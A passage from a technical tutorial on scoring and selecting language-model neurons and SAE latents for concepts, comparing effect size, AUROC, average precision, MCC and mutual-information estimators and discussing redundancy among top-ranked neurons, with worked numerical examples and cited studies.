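Neurons should therefore be ranked by effect size, with significance used only to screen out those whose apparent effect could be luck. Within a single dataset, sorting by the pooled t gives the same order as sorting by Cohen's d. The choice matters when results are compared across concepts with different numbers of examples, or when someone reports how many neurons are "significant" for each concept, since that count mostly reflects how much data each concept had. Ranking by p-value also fails to separate the strongest neurons, because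 beyond a t of about 38 the p-value is too small for standard computer arithmetic to store reliably, and they all tie at zero.

A mean difference can be large and statistically significant only because the two classes differ in an unintended way. Kantamneni and colleagues, again using SAE latents in Gemma-2-9B, tried to distinguish human text from ChatGPT text. A latent with one of the largest mean differences reached an AUROC of 0.82. It fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation, because the ChatGPT texts in the dataset were more likely to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space. The difference would have been significant on any test, and the researchers found its cause only by reading the tokens on which the latent fired.

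## AUROC, average precision and mutual information

Cohen's d and correlation summarise a neuron by its means and spreads. That is enough if its activations are normally distributed within each class, but many neurons' activations are not. Most SAE latents output exactly zero on nearly every example and a large value on a few. AUROC and average precision use the order of the activations, and mutual information uses the whole shape of their distribution, so these scores can rank such a latent very differently.

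### AUROC and the Mann–Whitney test

Any neuron can serve as a classifier if we call an example positive when the activation exceeds a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more positives but also more negatives. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of positives caught against the share of negatives caught at every threshold. AUROC is the area under that curve. It is 1 for a neuron that separates the classes perfectly and about 0.5 for a neuron unrelated to the label.

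This area equals the probability that a random positive example activates the neuron more than a random negative one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC}_j = \frac{1}{n_+n_-}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{pos}}\;\sum_{i'\in\,\text{neg}}\left(\mathbb{1}[x_{ij} > x_{i'j}] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[x_{ij} = x_{i'j}]\right)$$

Suppose a neuron outputs 9, 5 and 3 on three positives and 4 and 1 on two negatives. The positive has the higher activation in five of the six positive-negative pairs (the exception is 3 against 4), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

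The double sum is the statistic $U$ of the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one group tends to have larger values than another. Since $n_+n_-$ is the same for every neuron, sorting by $U$ and sorting by AUROC give the same list. There is no need to visit every pair. If $R_+$ is the sum of the positives' ranks, with the lowest activation ranked 1, then

$$U = R_+ - \frac{n_+(n_++1)}{2}$$

In the example the positives have ranks 2, 4 and 5, so $U = 11 - 6 = 5$.

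The test also gives the size of lucky deviations. For a neuron that is unrelated to the label and has no ties, AUROC has a mean of 0.5 and a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1}{12\,n_+n_-}}$$

AUROC depends only on the order of the activations, so multiplying a neuron's output by 10 doesn't change it, and one enormous spike counts no more than a value just above the rest. Reversing the sign of a neuron's output turns an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1, so a ranking should use the distance from 0.5 if it is meant to include neurons whose activations fall when the concept is present. If the activations are normally distributed with the same standard deviation in both classes, AUROC equals $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $d$ is Cohen's d and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the two measures rank neurons identically.

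In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) used AUROC to find neurons related to toxic language in eight models, from GPT2-XL to Falcon-40B. They recorded each neuron's highest value in each of 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments. They measured just before the non-linearity, which avoids some ties because a ReLU would turn every negative value into zero. They counted every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 as an "expert" and multiplied its output by 2(1 − AUROC), which would reduce the output to zero at an AUROC of 1 and leave it unchanged at 0.5. The strongest neurons had scaling factors of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, which corresponds to AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90.

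The cut-off of 0.5 is a very loose definition of an expert, because about half of all unrelated neurons score above it by chance. The number of experts is therefore not an estimate of how many neurons respond to toxicity. The scaling limits the harm, since a neuron at 0.514 keeps 97% of its output. With 500 positives and 2,000 negatives, the standard error is 0.014, and the Bonferroni threshold for half a million neurons would be an AUROC of about 0.58. *SGM* (2025), which applies the same score and scaling to models that take images as well as text, replaces 0.5 with an adjustable threshold.

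AUROC gives little credit to a neuron that fires rarely but only on the concept. Suppose a unit fires at a fixed strength on a share $a$ of positives and a share $b$ of negatives, and outputs zero otherwise. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2}$$

If a unit fires on 5% of positives and never on negatives, every example it fires on is positive. Its AUROC is still only 0.525, because the other 95% of positives tie with every negative.

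### Average precision and "expert" units

Average precision rewards a neuron for putting positives at the very top of its list. Sort the examples by activation, highest first, and at each positive compute the precision so far, which is the share of positives among the examples down to that point. The average of these values is the average precision. In terms of thresholds,

$$\text{AP}_j = \sum_t (R_t - R_{t-1})\,P_t$$

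where $P_t$ and $R_t$ are the precision and recall at the $t$-th threshold, counting down from the highest. The neuron with positives at 9, 5 and 3 has precision 1 at the first positive, 1 at the second and 3/4 at the third, so its average precision is 0.92.

Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, used this score to look for units specialised in single concepts. They built 1,641 concepts from sentences in which one word is labelled with its dictionary sense. For 1,344 concepts, the positive sentences contain a word in a given sense and the negative sentences lack the word. For the other 297, called homographs, the negative sentences contain the same word with a different meaning, such as "note" meaning a reminder in one set and a musical tone in the other. Each unit's response to a sentence was its maximum output over the tokens. The units were the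 outputs of four linear layers in every block, including attention layers, so they are a broader set than MLP neurons.

In RoBERTa-Large, a text-encoding model with 221,184 such units, the median number of units with an average precision of at least 0.95 was 7 per dictionary-sense concept. Chance cannot explain scores this high. Each concept had at least 100 positives and 100 negatives, and with 100 of each, the best of 221,184 unrelated units would reach an AUROC of only about 0.68 by chance. However, a unit that detects the word itself, whatever its meaning, scores just as well when no negative contains the word. The homograph concepts control for this, and only 15 of the 297 (5%) had a unit above 0.985, compared with 197 of the 1,344 dictionary-sense concepts (15%) above the stricter threshold of 0.997. In GPT2-Large, the layers that widen the representation inside the MLP, just before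 its non-linearity, had expert units for about 3.5 times as many concepts as the corresponding attention layers.

An unrelated neuron has an average precision of about $p$, the share of positives, instead of a fixed 0.5 as with AUROC. The 2020 dataset allowed 100 to 1,000 positive and 100 to 1,000 negative sentences per concept, so an unrelated neuron would score about 0.91 on a concept with 1,000 positives and 100 negatives. A fixed threshold of 0.95 is therefore much easier to reach for some concepts than for others. The follow-up, *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models* (Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff, 2021), kept average precision but used more negatives than positives, on the grounds that negatives vary more.

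Suau and colleagues said they switched to AUROC in their 2024 study because its baseline is fixed. To check that the switch was harmless, they ranked the units of MPT-7B by each score, set the top ones to zero, and found a similar trade-off between reduced toxicity and damage to the model's predictions. This test covered only one concept in one model, with one positive in every five examples, and the two scores diverge much more when positives are rare.

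### Scores at a single threshold

A simpler option is to choose one threshold per neuron and score the yes-or-no answers it produces. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is a common choice. Another is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the ordinary correlation between the thresholded activation and the label:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

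where TN is the number of true negatives. It is 0 for a classifier no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. When the concept is rare and the classifier beats chance by a wide margin, MCC is close to $\sqrt{\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}$, the geometric mean. A geometric mean penalises an imbalance less than a harmonic mean does, so MCC is kinder than F1 to units with high precision and low recall.

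Both scores are popular for SAE latents because zero is a natural threshold for them. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) scored latents by MCC to find those related to concepts such as animals and countries, and kept the top k. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a system that flags unsafe text while a model is still writing it, used F1 in one variant. A latent "predicts" unsafe if it fires anywhere in the response. This variant treated the three latents with the highest F1 as strong indicators and gave the top 10,000 to a classifier.

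The scores can rank neurons differently when the concept is rare. Suppose 1% of examples are positive, and two units each output either zero or a fixed positive number. One fires on 10% of the positives and none of the negatives. The other fires on 30% of the positives and 20% of the negatives.

| Score | Fires on 10% of positives, 0% of negatives | Fires on 30% of positives, 20% of negatives | Useless unit |
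|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Average precision | 0.109 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| F1 when firing means "yes" | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| MCC | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0 |

AUROC ranks the two units equally, although 98.5% of the examples on which the noisy unit fires are negatives. Every other score is much higher for the selective unit. Average precision and MCC are therefore better for finding a clean detector of a rare concept, while AUROC is more suitable for dense neurons that shift a little on every example.

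Choosing the threshold that maximizes F1 can make a selective unit look no better than a useless one. If the classes are balanced, labelling every example positive gives an F1 of 0.67. A unit that fires on 5% of positives and no negatives has an F1 of 0.095 at the threshold that separates firing from silence. The search would therefore choose the threshold that labels everything positive, and the unit would tie with useless ones at 0.67. MCC does not have this problem. Searching for the best threshold also inflates any threshold-based score by chance, so the threshold must be chosen on one set of examples and the score reported on another.

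### Mutual information and its ceiling

Mutual information measures how much uncertainty about the label disappears once we know the activation. Uncertainty here means entropy. For a label that is positive with probability $p$,

$$H(Y) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

in bits. The natural logarithm gives nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. The mutual information between the activation $X$ and the label is

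$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X) = \sum_y \int p(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}\,dx$$

where $H(Y\mid X)$ is the entropy of the label that remains, on average, after seeing the activation. It is zero only if the two are independent. No reversible change to the activation, such as rescaling it or reversing its sign, affects it.

The remaining entropy cannot be negative, so mutual information can never exceed $H(Y)$. This ceiling is 1 bit for balanced classes, 0.50 bits for one positive in nine, and 0.08 bits for one in a hundred. A neuron that carries 0.07 bits about a label is therefore nearly useless if the classes are balanced but nearly perfect if one example in a hundred is positive. Dividing by $H(Y)$ makes scores comparable across concepts. Labels with more values can have higher ceilings. Neuroscientists use mutual information to measure how much a cell's response reveals about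 a stimulus. *Auditory Stimuli Coding by Postsynaptic Potential and Local Field Potential Features* uses 32 tones, so the ceiling would be 5 bits if each tone were equally frequent.

In the table above, the selective unit has 0.0067 bits of mutual information with the concept and the noisy unit has 0.0004, so mutual information ranks the selective unit higher, as average precision and MCC do. Mutual information has no sign, so one has to check the activations separately to see whether the neuron's activation rises or falls on the concept.

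If activations are normal with equal spread in both classes, mutual information increases with $|d|$, the absolute value of Cohen's d. It therefore ranks such neurons in the same order as $|d|$ but takes more computation. For a weak neuron, it is about $r^2/2$ nats, where $r$ is the correlation. Mutual information can add to what Cohen's d shows only when activations are distributed differently.

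### Thresholds and histograms

The definition requires the true distribution of activations, which nobody has. The cheapest estimate turns the activation into "above threshold" or "below threshold" and counts the four combinations with the label. More generally, if we cut the range of activations into $B$ bins, and $n_{by}$ is the number of examples in bin $b$ with label $y$, the estimate is

$$\hat I = \sum_{b}\sum_{y}\frac{n_{by}}{n}\log_2\frac{n\,n_{by}}{n_b\,n_y}$$

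where $n_b$ and $n_y$ are the totals for the bin and the label. Grouping activations can only discard information, so coarse bins give too low a value on large samples. One threshold loses nothing for a latent that is either off or on at a fixed strength, and it can lose most of the information in a neuron that responds at both ends of its range.

Fine bins err the other way. If each example has a bin to itself, every bin contains a single label, and the estimate equals the ceiling $H(Y)$ for any neuron at all. With two classes and an unrelated neuron, the estimate is too high by about

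$$\frac{B-1}{2n\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

on average. For 20 bins and 200 examples this is 0.07 bits. The best of 4,096 unrelated neurons would reach about 0.17 bits, since $2n\hat I$, with $\hat I$ in nats, approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $B-1$ degrees of freedom.

The bias can affect the ranking because it differs between neurons. $B$ in the formula counts only bins that contain examples. A dense neuron fills all 20, while an SAE latent that is either off or on at one strength fills two and has a bias of only 0.004 bits. A dense neuron with no information could therefore outrank a latent that carries 0.03 bits.

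The placement of the bins also affects the estimate. With bins of equal width, one very large activation can stretch the range so far that nearly all other examples land in the same bin. Bins with equal numbers of examples avoid this, but the counts can't be equal for a latent that is zero on 95% of examples, because all the zeros have to go in the same bin.

Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, tested how much bin size matters on 100 datasets of 10,000 points from each of two distributions whose mutual information he could calculate exactly. The best bins held about 100 points for one distribution and about 600 for the other, although the datasets had the same size and the same mix of labels. A rule based only on dataset size and label mix therefore cannot pick the best bin size for both.

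### Ross's nearest-neighbour method

Ross's alternative avoids bins by looking at the neighbours of each example. It builds on a method for two continuous variables from *Estimating Mutual Information*, a 2004 paper by Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger. The user chooses a small number of neighbours $\kappa$ (usually written $k$, which already stands for the number of neurons kept). For each example $i$ and a given neuron:

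1. Among the other examples with the same label, find the $\kappa$-th closest in activation. Call the distance to it $d_i$.
2. Count all the other examples, whatever their label, whose activation lies within $d_i$ of example $i$. Call the count $m_i$. It includes the $\kappa$-th neighbour.
3. Combine these with the total number of examples $n$ and the number $n_{y_i}$ that share the label of example $i$, including $i$ itself.

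The estimate is the average over all examples:

$$\hat I = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\psi(n) - \psi(n_{y_i}) + \psi(\kappa) - \psi(m_i)\right]\ \text{nats}$$

Here $\psi$ is the digamma function. For whole numbers it starts at $\psi(1) = -0.577$ and follows the rule $\psi(w+1) = \psi(w) + 1/w$, and for large $w$ it is very close to $\ln w$. If we replace it with the logarithm, the term for one example becomes

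$$\ln\frac{\kappa/m_i}{n_{y_i}/n}$$

The mutual information estimate compares the fraction of an example's neighbours that share its label with the fraction of the whole dataset that has that label. If the label is twice as common among the neighbours as in the dataset, the example contributes about $\ln 2$ nats, or 1 bit.

With 20 examples, ten of each class, and $\kappa = 3$, a positive example whose three closest neighbours are all positive has $m_i = 3$ and contributes $\psi(20) - \psi(10) = 0.72$ nats, or 1.04 bits. If its third-closest positive neighbour is only its sixth-closest neighbour overall, it contributes $0.72 - (1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) = -0.06$ nats. Half of those six neighbours share its label, the same proportion as in the whole dataset, so the activation gives almost no information about the label there. On small samples, the estimate can therefore go slightly above the 1-bit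 ceiling or below zero.

In Ross's tests the method was far more accurate than binning, except when the bin size was close to the best one. It worked consistently with a low $\kappa$. Raising $\kappa$ reduces random error but blurs the distribution, since the method treats the density as constant within each neighbourhood. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026), which selects test questions that predict a model's overall benchmark score, tried values from 3 to 9 with the same estimator. For questions marked right or wrong, 5 worked best and the results became clearly worse above 7. Those experiments had at most 50 models as data points, so they resemble a probe with few labels more than a scan over thousands of passages. The size of the rarer class also limits $\kappa$, since with only ten positives, $\kappa = 7$ would reach across most of the class.

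The nearest-neighbour approach is also less biased than a histogram on unrelated neurons. *MIC* (2008), a paper on clustering, reports that the 2004 estimators seem to be strictly unbiased when the true mutual information is zero. Their estimates still have random error, so the highest score among many unrelated neurons is positive.

### Silent neurons and ties

Ross's formula assumes that no two activations are equal, which is false for most SAE latents and for ReLU neurons. Suppose a latent outputs 10 on 50 of 1,000 positives, and zero on the other positives and on all 1,000 negatives. For an example with activation zero, the third-nearest neighbour with the same label is at distance zero, and so are all 1,949 other examples with activation zero. The formula then compares $\kappa = 3$ with $m_i = 1{,}949$, as if only 3 of those 1,949 neighbours shared the example's label, when about half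 of them do. The average over all examples is about −8.5 bits, while the true value is 0.025 bits.

*Estimating Mutual Information for Discrete-Continuous Mixtures* (2017) fixes this by replacing $\kappa$ with the number of examples that match in both activation and label whenever the distance to the $\kappa$-th neighbour is zero. For the silent positives above, $\kappa$ becomes 949 instead of 3, which is comparable with 1,949. The estimate then reduces to counting for tied values and keeps the nearest-neighbour formula for the rest. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) also uses the plain logarithm for tied points instead of the digamma, which was designed for data without ties. The difference is at most $1/w$ for a count of $w$, so it hardly matters when hundreds of examples tie. The Python library scikit-learn instead breaks the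 ties by adding a tiny amount of random noise to the activations.

GELU neurons rarely produce exact ties, but they produce many values very close to zero. Mutual information and AUROC don't depend on how small these values are, so both need the same minimum spread as the scores that divide by a variance.

### A null distribution for the ranks

To tell whether a neuron's mutual information is surprisingly high, we need to know what values unrelated neurons would produce. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) proposes a test that takes little computation. In neuroscience, a grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that responds to only one concept. Knauer and Rodner compute the mutual information between each of $N$ units and each of $C$ concepts, but their null distributions are for two quantities derived from the ranks of these values, not for mutual information itself.

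The surprisal of a unit for a concept is $-\ln$ of the share of units whose mutual information with that concept is at least as high. The selectivity is this surprisal divided by the sum of the unit's surprisals over all $C$ concepts. If no unit favours any concept and all the values are independent, the share is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 when $N$ is large. The surprisal then follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the selectivity follows a Beta(1, C − 1) distribution, so that

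$$P(\text{selectivity} \ge s) = (1-s)^{C-1}$$

For each unit and concept, they take the smaller of the two p-values and multiply it by $2NC$ to correct for the number of tests.

The surprisal half of this test can never reach significance. The share of units is smallest for the top unit, at $1/N$, and multiplying that by $2NC$ gives $2C$, far above 0.05. The top unit also has a surprisal of $\ln N$ whether it detects the concept or all the units are noise. Significance therefore depends only on selectivity, as Knauer and Rodner acknowledge.

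They applied the test to TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The concepts were hospital diagnosis codes, and the units were the 2,304 dimensions of the model's internal representations across 12 layers, not neurons of a language model. In two of four prediction tasks, the unit with the best combination of surprisal and selectivity was significant. The unit for congenital malformations had a selectivity of 0.73 and a surprisal of 6.13, which means it ranked fifth among the 2,304 units for that code. The unit for transport accidents had a selectivity of 0.62 and a surprisal of 5.80, which means it ranked seventh. The p-values assume that units are independent, but neurons that read the same residual stream are not. Mutual information itself can be tested without that assumption by shuffling the labels and recording the highest score in the model, as for the mean difference.

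### Four neurons, four rankings

Suppose half of the examples are positive, and consider four neurons, of which A and B are the pair that earlier showed the effect of scale:

- Neuron A averages 5 on positives and 4 on negatives, with a standard deviation of 4 in each class.
- Neuron B averages 0.5 on positives and 0.1 on negatives, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each class.
- Neuron C outputs 10 on 5% of positives and 0 on everything else.
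- Neuron D outputs 0 or 2, equally often, on positives and always 1 on negatives.

The activations of A and B are normally distributed within each class. The values below are for the true distributions, without sampling error.

| Neuron | Mean difference | Correlation | AUROC | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.12 | 0.570 | 0.011 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.89 | 0.998 | 0.913 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.525 | 0.025 |
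| D | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 |

The mean difference ranks the neurons in the order A, C, B, D. Correlation gives B, C, A, D. AUROC gives B, A, C, D. Mutual information gives D, B, C, A.

A ranks above B on the mean difference, the only one of the four scores that depends on scale, and below B on the other three.

AUROC ranks A above C, and mutual information ranks C above A, because A provides weak evidence on every example while C provides conclusive evidence on a few. AUROC compares pairs of one positive and one negative example. On A, the positive has a 57% chance of scoring higher. On C, the positive scores higher in 5% of pairs and the other 95% are ties. Mutual information measures the reduction in uncertainty about the label. C fires on 2.5% of all examples and removes the whole bit of uncertainty on each of them, which accounts for nearly all of its 0.025 bits, while A removes only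 0.011 bits in total.

Class balance affects this comparison. If only one example in a hundred is positive, A's correlation falls to 0.02 and C's rises to 0.22, because A now produces far more false alarms and C still produces none. The AUROCs stay at 0.570 for A and 0.525 for C.

D is perfectly informative, since an output of 1 always means negative and any other output means positive. But its average output is the same for both classes, so the mean difference and the correlation are zero. Its AUROC is 0.5 because half the positives lie above every negative and half lie below. Its average precision is 0.75 because the positives for which it outputs 2 rank first. A single threshold between 1 and 2 captures only 0.31 bits of D's information, while the best single threshold captures 0.84 of B's 0.91 bits and all of C's.

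A linear probe trained on D alone gives every example a probability of one half. The slope of the logistic loss at zero weight is proportional to the mean difference, which is zero here, and the loss is convex, so the best weight is zero. A ranking by mutual information can therefore select a neuron that the k-sparse probe fitted afterwards cannot use. The language model can still use D, because two ReLU neurons in a later layer, one computing max(0, D − 1) and the other max(0, 1 − D), add up to a perfect detector.

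The measures may disagree less on real neurons than on these four. The main variant of NExT-Guard ranked SAE latents by signal-to-noise ratio, and Fang and colleagues compared that ranking with ones from thresholded F1, Pearson correlation and nearest-neighbour mutual information. They describe the rankings as "highly consistent" but give no figure for the overlap. A latent that is zero on all the negatives also cannot behave like D, because its output never goes below zero, so none of its positives can lie below the negatives.

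A gated neuron's output may be negative, so it might be strongly positive on some examples of a concept, strongly negative on others, and near zero on the rest. Splitting each gated neuron into positive and negative parts before scoring lets the mean difference detect this pattern. If D is measured relative to its value on negatives, each part would fire on half of the positives and no negatives, and a linear probe with both parts would separate the classes perfectly.

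## What happens when high-scoring neurons are redundant

Ranking neurons by |d| gives the best set of k if the neurons are independent within each class, but the highest-scoring neurons often respond to the same thing. The top k may then be one good neuron and k − 1 near-copies of it. *Machine-assisted discovery of relationships in astronomy* (2013) cites work by Cover from 1974 for the point that "the m best features are not the best m features".

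### How much a correlated neuron adds

Suppose k neurons all have the same Cohen's d. Scale each one to a standard deviation of 1 within each class, so that its mean difference is also d, and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them within a class. The neurons are interchangeable, so the best linear classifier gives them equal weights, and we only need to look at their sum. The mean difference of the sum is $kd$. Its variance consists of k variances of 1 and k(k − 1) covariances of ρ:

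$$k + k(k-1)\rho = k\,[1+(k-1)\rho]$$

Dividing the squared mean difference by the variance gives the squared separation of the whole set:

$$D^2 = \frac{k^2d^2}{k\,[1+(k-1)\rho]} = \frac{k\,d^2}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With ρ = 0, this is $kd^2$, as before. With positive ρ, $D^2$ levels off at $d^2/\rho$ as k grows, so however many of these neurons there are, their $D^2$ never exceeds that of 1/ρ independent ones. The table gives D for neurons with d = 1.

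| ρ | 2 neurons | 8 neurons | 64 neurons | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 8.00 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.35 | 2.17 | 2.96 | 3.16 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.33 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| 0.9 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

Suppose a researcher wants to choose two of three neurons. Two have d = 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with each other, and the third has d = 0.6 and is independent of both. Ranking by d picks the two correlated neurons, which together give D = 1.03 and an AUROC of 0.766, barely better than the 0.760 of either one alone. Combining one of them with the third gives $D = \sqrt{1 + 0.36} = 1.17$ and an AUROC of 0.795.

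The independent neuron could be much weaker and still be the better partner. A second neuron with d = 1 adds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) to $D^2$, which is 0.053 when ρ = 0.9. An independent neuron adds the same amount with a d of only 0.23. (If ρ is negative, the denominator of the formula falls below 1 and the pair does better than two independent neurons.)

### Correlation that comes from the label

The ρ in the formula is the correlation within a class, which can differ greatly from the correlation over the whole dataset. Two neurons that both rise on French passages will correlate over a mixture of French and other passages, even if they are uncorrelated within each class. When the correlation within classes is zero, the correlation over the whole dataset is exactly the product of the two neurons' correlations with the label.

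Guyon and Elisseeff illustrate this with two variables that have independent noise, a standard deviation of 1 and class means of −1 and 1, so each has d = 2. Their correlation over both classes is 0.5, but using both raises the separation from 2 to 2√2. If each neuron had d = 4, the overall correlation would be 0.8, and adding the second neuron would cut the error rate of a midway threshold from 2.3% to 0.2%. A rule that discards any neuron with an overall correlation above 0.7 would lose that improvement.

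Subtracting each class's mean from a neuron's activations before computing correlations removes the correlation that comes from the label alone. Cavus and colleagues did not do this in their study of Gemma 3 4B. They found that 19 of the 22 neurons that L1-penalised regression selected across three question-answering datasets had an overall correlation above 0.7 with some unselected neuron. The label alone is unlikely to explain this. If the neurons in such a pair were uncorrelated within each class, both would need a correlation of about 0.84 with the label, which for balanced classes means a single-neuron AUROC of about 0.98. On the trivia questions, the ten selected neurons together reached an AUROC of only 0.82.

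### Minimum redundancy, maximum relevance

Peng, Long and Ding (2005) proposed a well-known correction to ranking, minimum-redundancy maximum-relevance selection (mRMR). In the form that *Optimal Data Reduction under Information-Theoretic Criteria* (2025) gives, it looks for the set S of neurons that maximises

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S} I(x_j;Y) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|^2}\sum_{j,l\in S} I(x_j;x_l)$$

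The average on the left is relevance, the mutual information between each neuron's activation and the label. The average on the right is redundancy, the mutual information between pairs of neurons. The usual search is a forward selection that starts with the most relevant neuron and then keeps adding the candidate with the highest value of

$$I(x_j;Y) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S} I(x_s;x_j)$$

where S holds the neurons already chosen. *Maximum Relevance and Minimum Redundancy Feature Selection Methods* (2019) uses this step to select variables for a marketing platform.

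Suppose the first neuron chosen has d = 1, the classes are balanced, and all activations are normally distributed within each class. Here are four candidates for the second neuron, with all quantities in bits.

| Candidate | Information about the label | Information shared with the first neuron | mRMR score | Information it really adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1, ρ = 0.9 | 0.161 | 1.351 | −1.190 | 0.008 |
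| d = 1, ρ = 0.5 | 0.161 | 0.322 | −0.161 | 0.046 |
| d = 0.6, ρ = 0 | 0.062 | 0.012 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| d = 0, ρ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

mRMR correctly prefers the independent neuron with d = 0.6. But it also puts the useless neuron in the last row above the neuron with ρ = 0.5, which would add almost as much as the winner. The reason is that the score leaves out a term. The information that a candidate adds to one chosen neuron is

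$$I(x_j;Y\mid x_s) = I(x_j;Y) - I(x_s;x_j) + I(x_s;x_j\mid Y)$$

The last term is the information the two neurons share within each class. It offsets most of the penalty, because much of what they share may be unrelated to the label. In this example, mRMR ranks any neuron with d = 1 below a useless one once ρ exceeds about 0.3.

The method makes the opposite error when the set is large, because the penalty is averaged over the neurons already chosen. Suppose it has chosen 50 neurons with d = 1 and independent noise. A near-copy of one of them (ρ = 0.9) shares 1.35 bits with that neuron and about 0.03 with each of the others, so its average penalty is only 0.06 and it scores about 0.10. A new independent neuron with d = 0.6 still scores 0.05. The method would take the near-copy, although the independent neuron adds about seven times as much to $D^2$.

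Brown, Pocock and colleagues (2012), in *Conditional Likelihood Maximisation*, showed that mRMR and many similar scores approximate one objective, the likelihood of the labels given the selected variables. They also warned that the usual advice to avoid highly correlated variables is not strictly correct. After many experiments, they recommended a different score, joint mutual information. For each chosen neuron $x_s$, this score takes $I(x_jx_s;Y)$, the information that $x_s$ and the candidate $x_j$ together carry about the label, and adds up the results. When only one neuron has been chosen, it ranks the four candidates by the last column of the table.

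All these methods need information about pairs of neurons. To choose 128 of the 4,096 neurons in a layer of Pythia 410M, step-by-step mRMR compares each newly chosen neuron with all the remaining ones, about 512,000 pairs in total. Choosing 128 of the 348,160 neurons in Gemma 3 4B takes 44 million pairs, while a plain ranking takes 348,160 scores. Each pair also needs an estimate of the mutual information between two continuous variables. *High-Dimensional Feature Selection by Feature-Wise Kernelized Lasso* (2012) lists as weaknesses of mRMR that such estimates are unreliable on small samples and that step-by-step search tends to settle on a set that is only locally optimal. A version that takes less computation replaces mutual information with the F-statistic for relevance and correlation for redundancy. MathWorks' code page *mRMR Feature Selection (using mutual information computation)*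 suggests both, among other substitutes.

### Pruning by pairwise correlation

A simpler correction goes down the ranked list from the top and keeps a neuron only if its absolute correlation with every neuron already kept is below a threshold, such as 0.9. This rule depends only on the closest match among the kept neurons, so it catches a near-copy that mRMR misses when the set is large because mRMR averages over the whole set.

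Correlations take much less computation than mutual information, but the number of pairs still limits the method. Gemma 3 4B has 60.6 billion pairs of neurons, and storing one four-byte number for each would take about 240 gigabytes. A shortlist of the 1,000 best neurons has only 499,500 pairs, and one small matrix multiplication gives all their correlations. The shortlist must be long enough to include independent neurons. If its 1,000 neurons are all versions of five signals, pruning leaves about five neurons, and the shortlist has already excluded any independent neuron ranked lower.

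Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, applied the same idea without labels to two whole language models, BERT and XLNet. They counted each dimension of each layer's output as a neuron, which gives 9,984 neurons per model. They computed the correlation between every pair of neurons on about 44,000 tokens of text, grouped correlated neurons into clusters and kept one neuron from each cluster at random. They then trained classifiers on the remaining neurons for tasks such as tagging parts of speech and judging sentiment. On average, they could remove 85% of the neurons in BERT and 92% of those in XLNet without losing accuracy.

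This does not mean that 85% of BERT's units were near-copies, because the clustering used a distance of one minus the absolute correlation, with a threshold of 0.7, so units with a correlation of only about 0.3 could share a cluster. The classifier also still had about 1,500 units. At a much stricter threshold, about 95% of clusters contained only units from the same layer or adjacent layers. This is partly expected in the residual stream, where a dimension keeps much of its value from one layer to the next. MLP neurons do not inherit their values this way, so checking only adjacent layers might miss more of their redundancy.

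### Top-scoring neurons against random ones

If many neurons carry the same signal, a random set should do nearly as well as a selected one once it is large enough. The formula for $D^2$ shows why. Suppose all the neurons in a layer respond to one underlying signal, and each adds independent noise. Let $D_f$ be the separation of the signal itself, and let $a$ be a neuron's correlation with the signal within a class. Each neuron then has $d = aD_f$, and two neurons with the same $a$ have $\rho = a^2$. As the set grows, $D^2$ approaches $d^2/\rho = D_f^2$ whatever the value of $a$, so weak neurons approach the same limit as strong ones, but it takes more of them to get close to it.

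The following AUROCs are for an illustrative signal with $D_f = 1.25$, which puts the ceiling at 0.812.

| Neurons | Selected neurons (a = 0.7) | Random neurons (a = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.732 | 0.570 |
| 8 | 0.797 | 0.671 |
| 50 | 0.809 | 0.766 |
| 500 | 0.811 | 0.806 |

Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, found a similar pattern among neurons that signal hallucination in medical question answering. They tested the general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and three 7-billion-parameter models with extra training on medical text: BioMistral, Meditron and PMC-LLaMA. Each model answered about 21,000 questions from four medical datasets. Around the point where the answer begins, they recorded each MLP neuron's gate value $\sigma(g)$ instead of the full product. They ranked the neurons in one layer by the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC. Then they trained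 a logistic-regression probe on the top k and used five-fold cross-validation to compare it with probes on random neurons from the same layer.

With k = 500, about 3.5% of the layer in BioMistral and 4.5% in Meditron, the two kinds of set did almost equally well:

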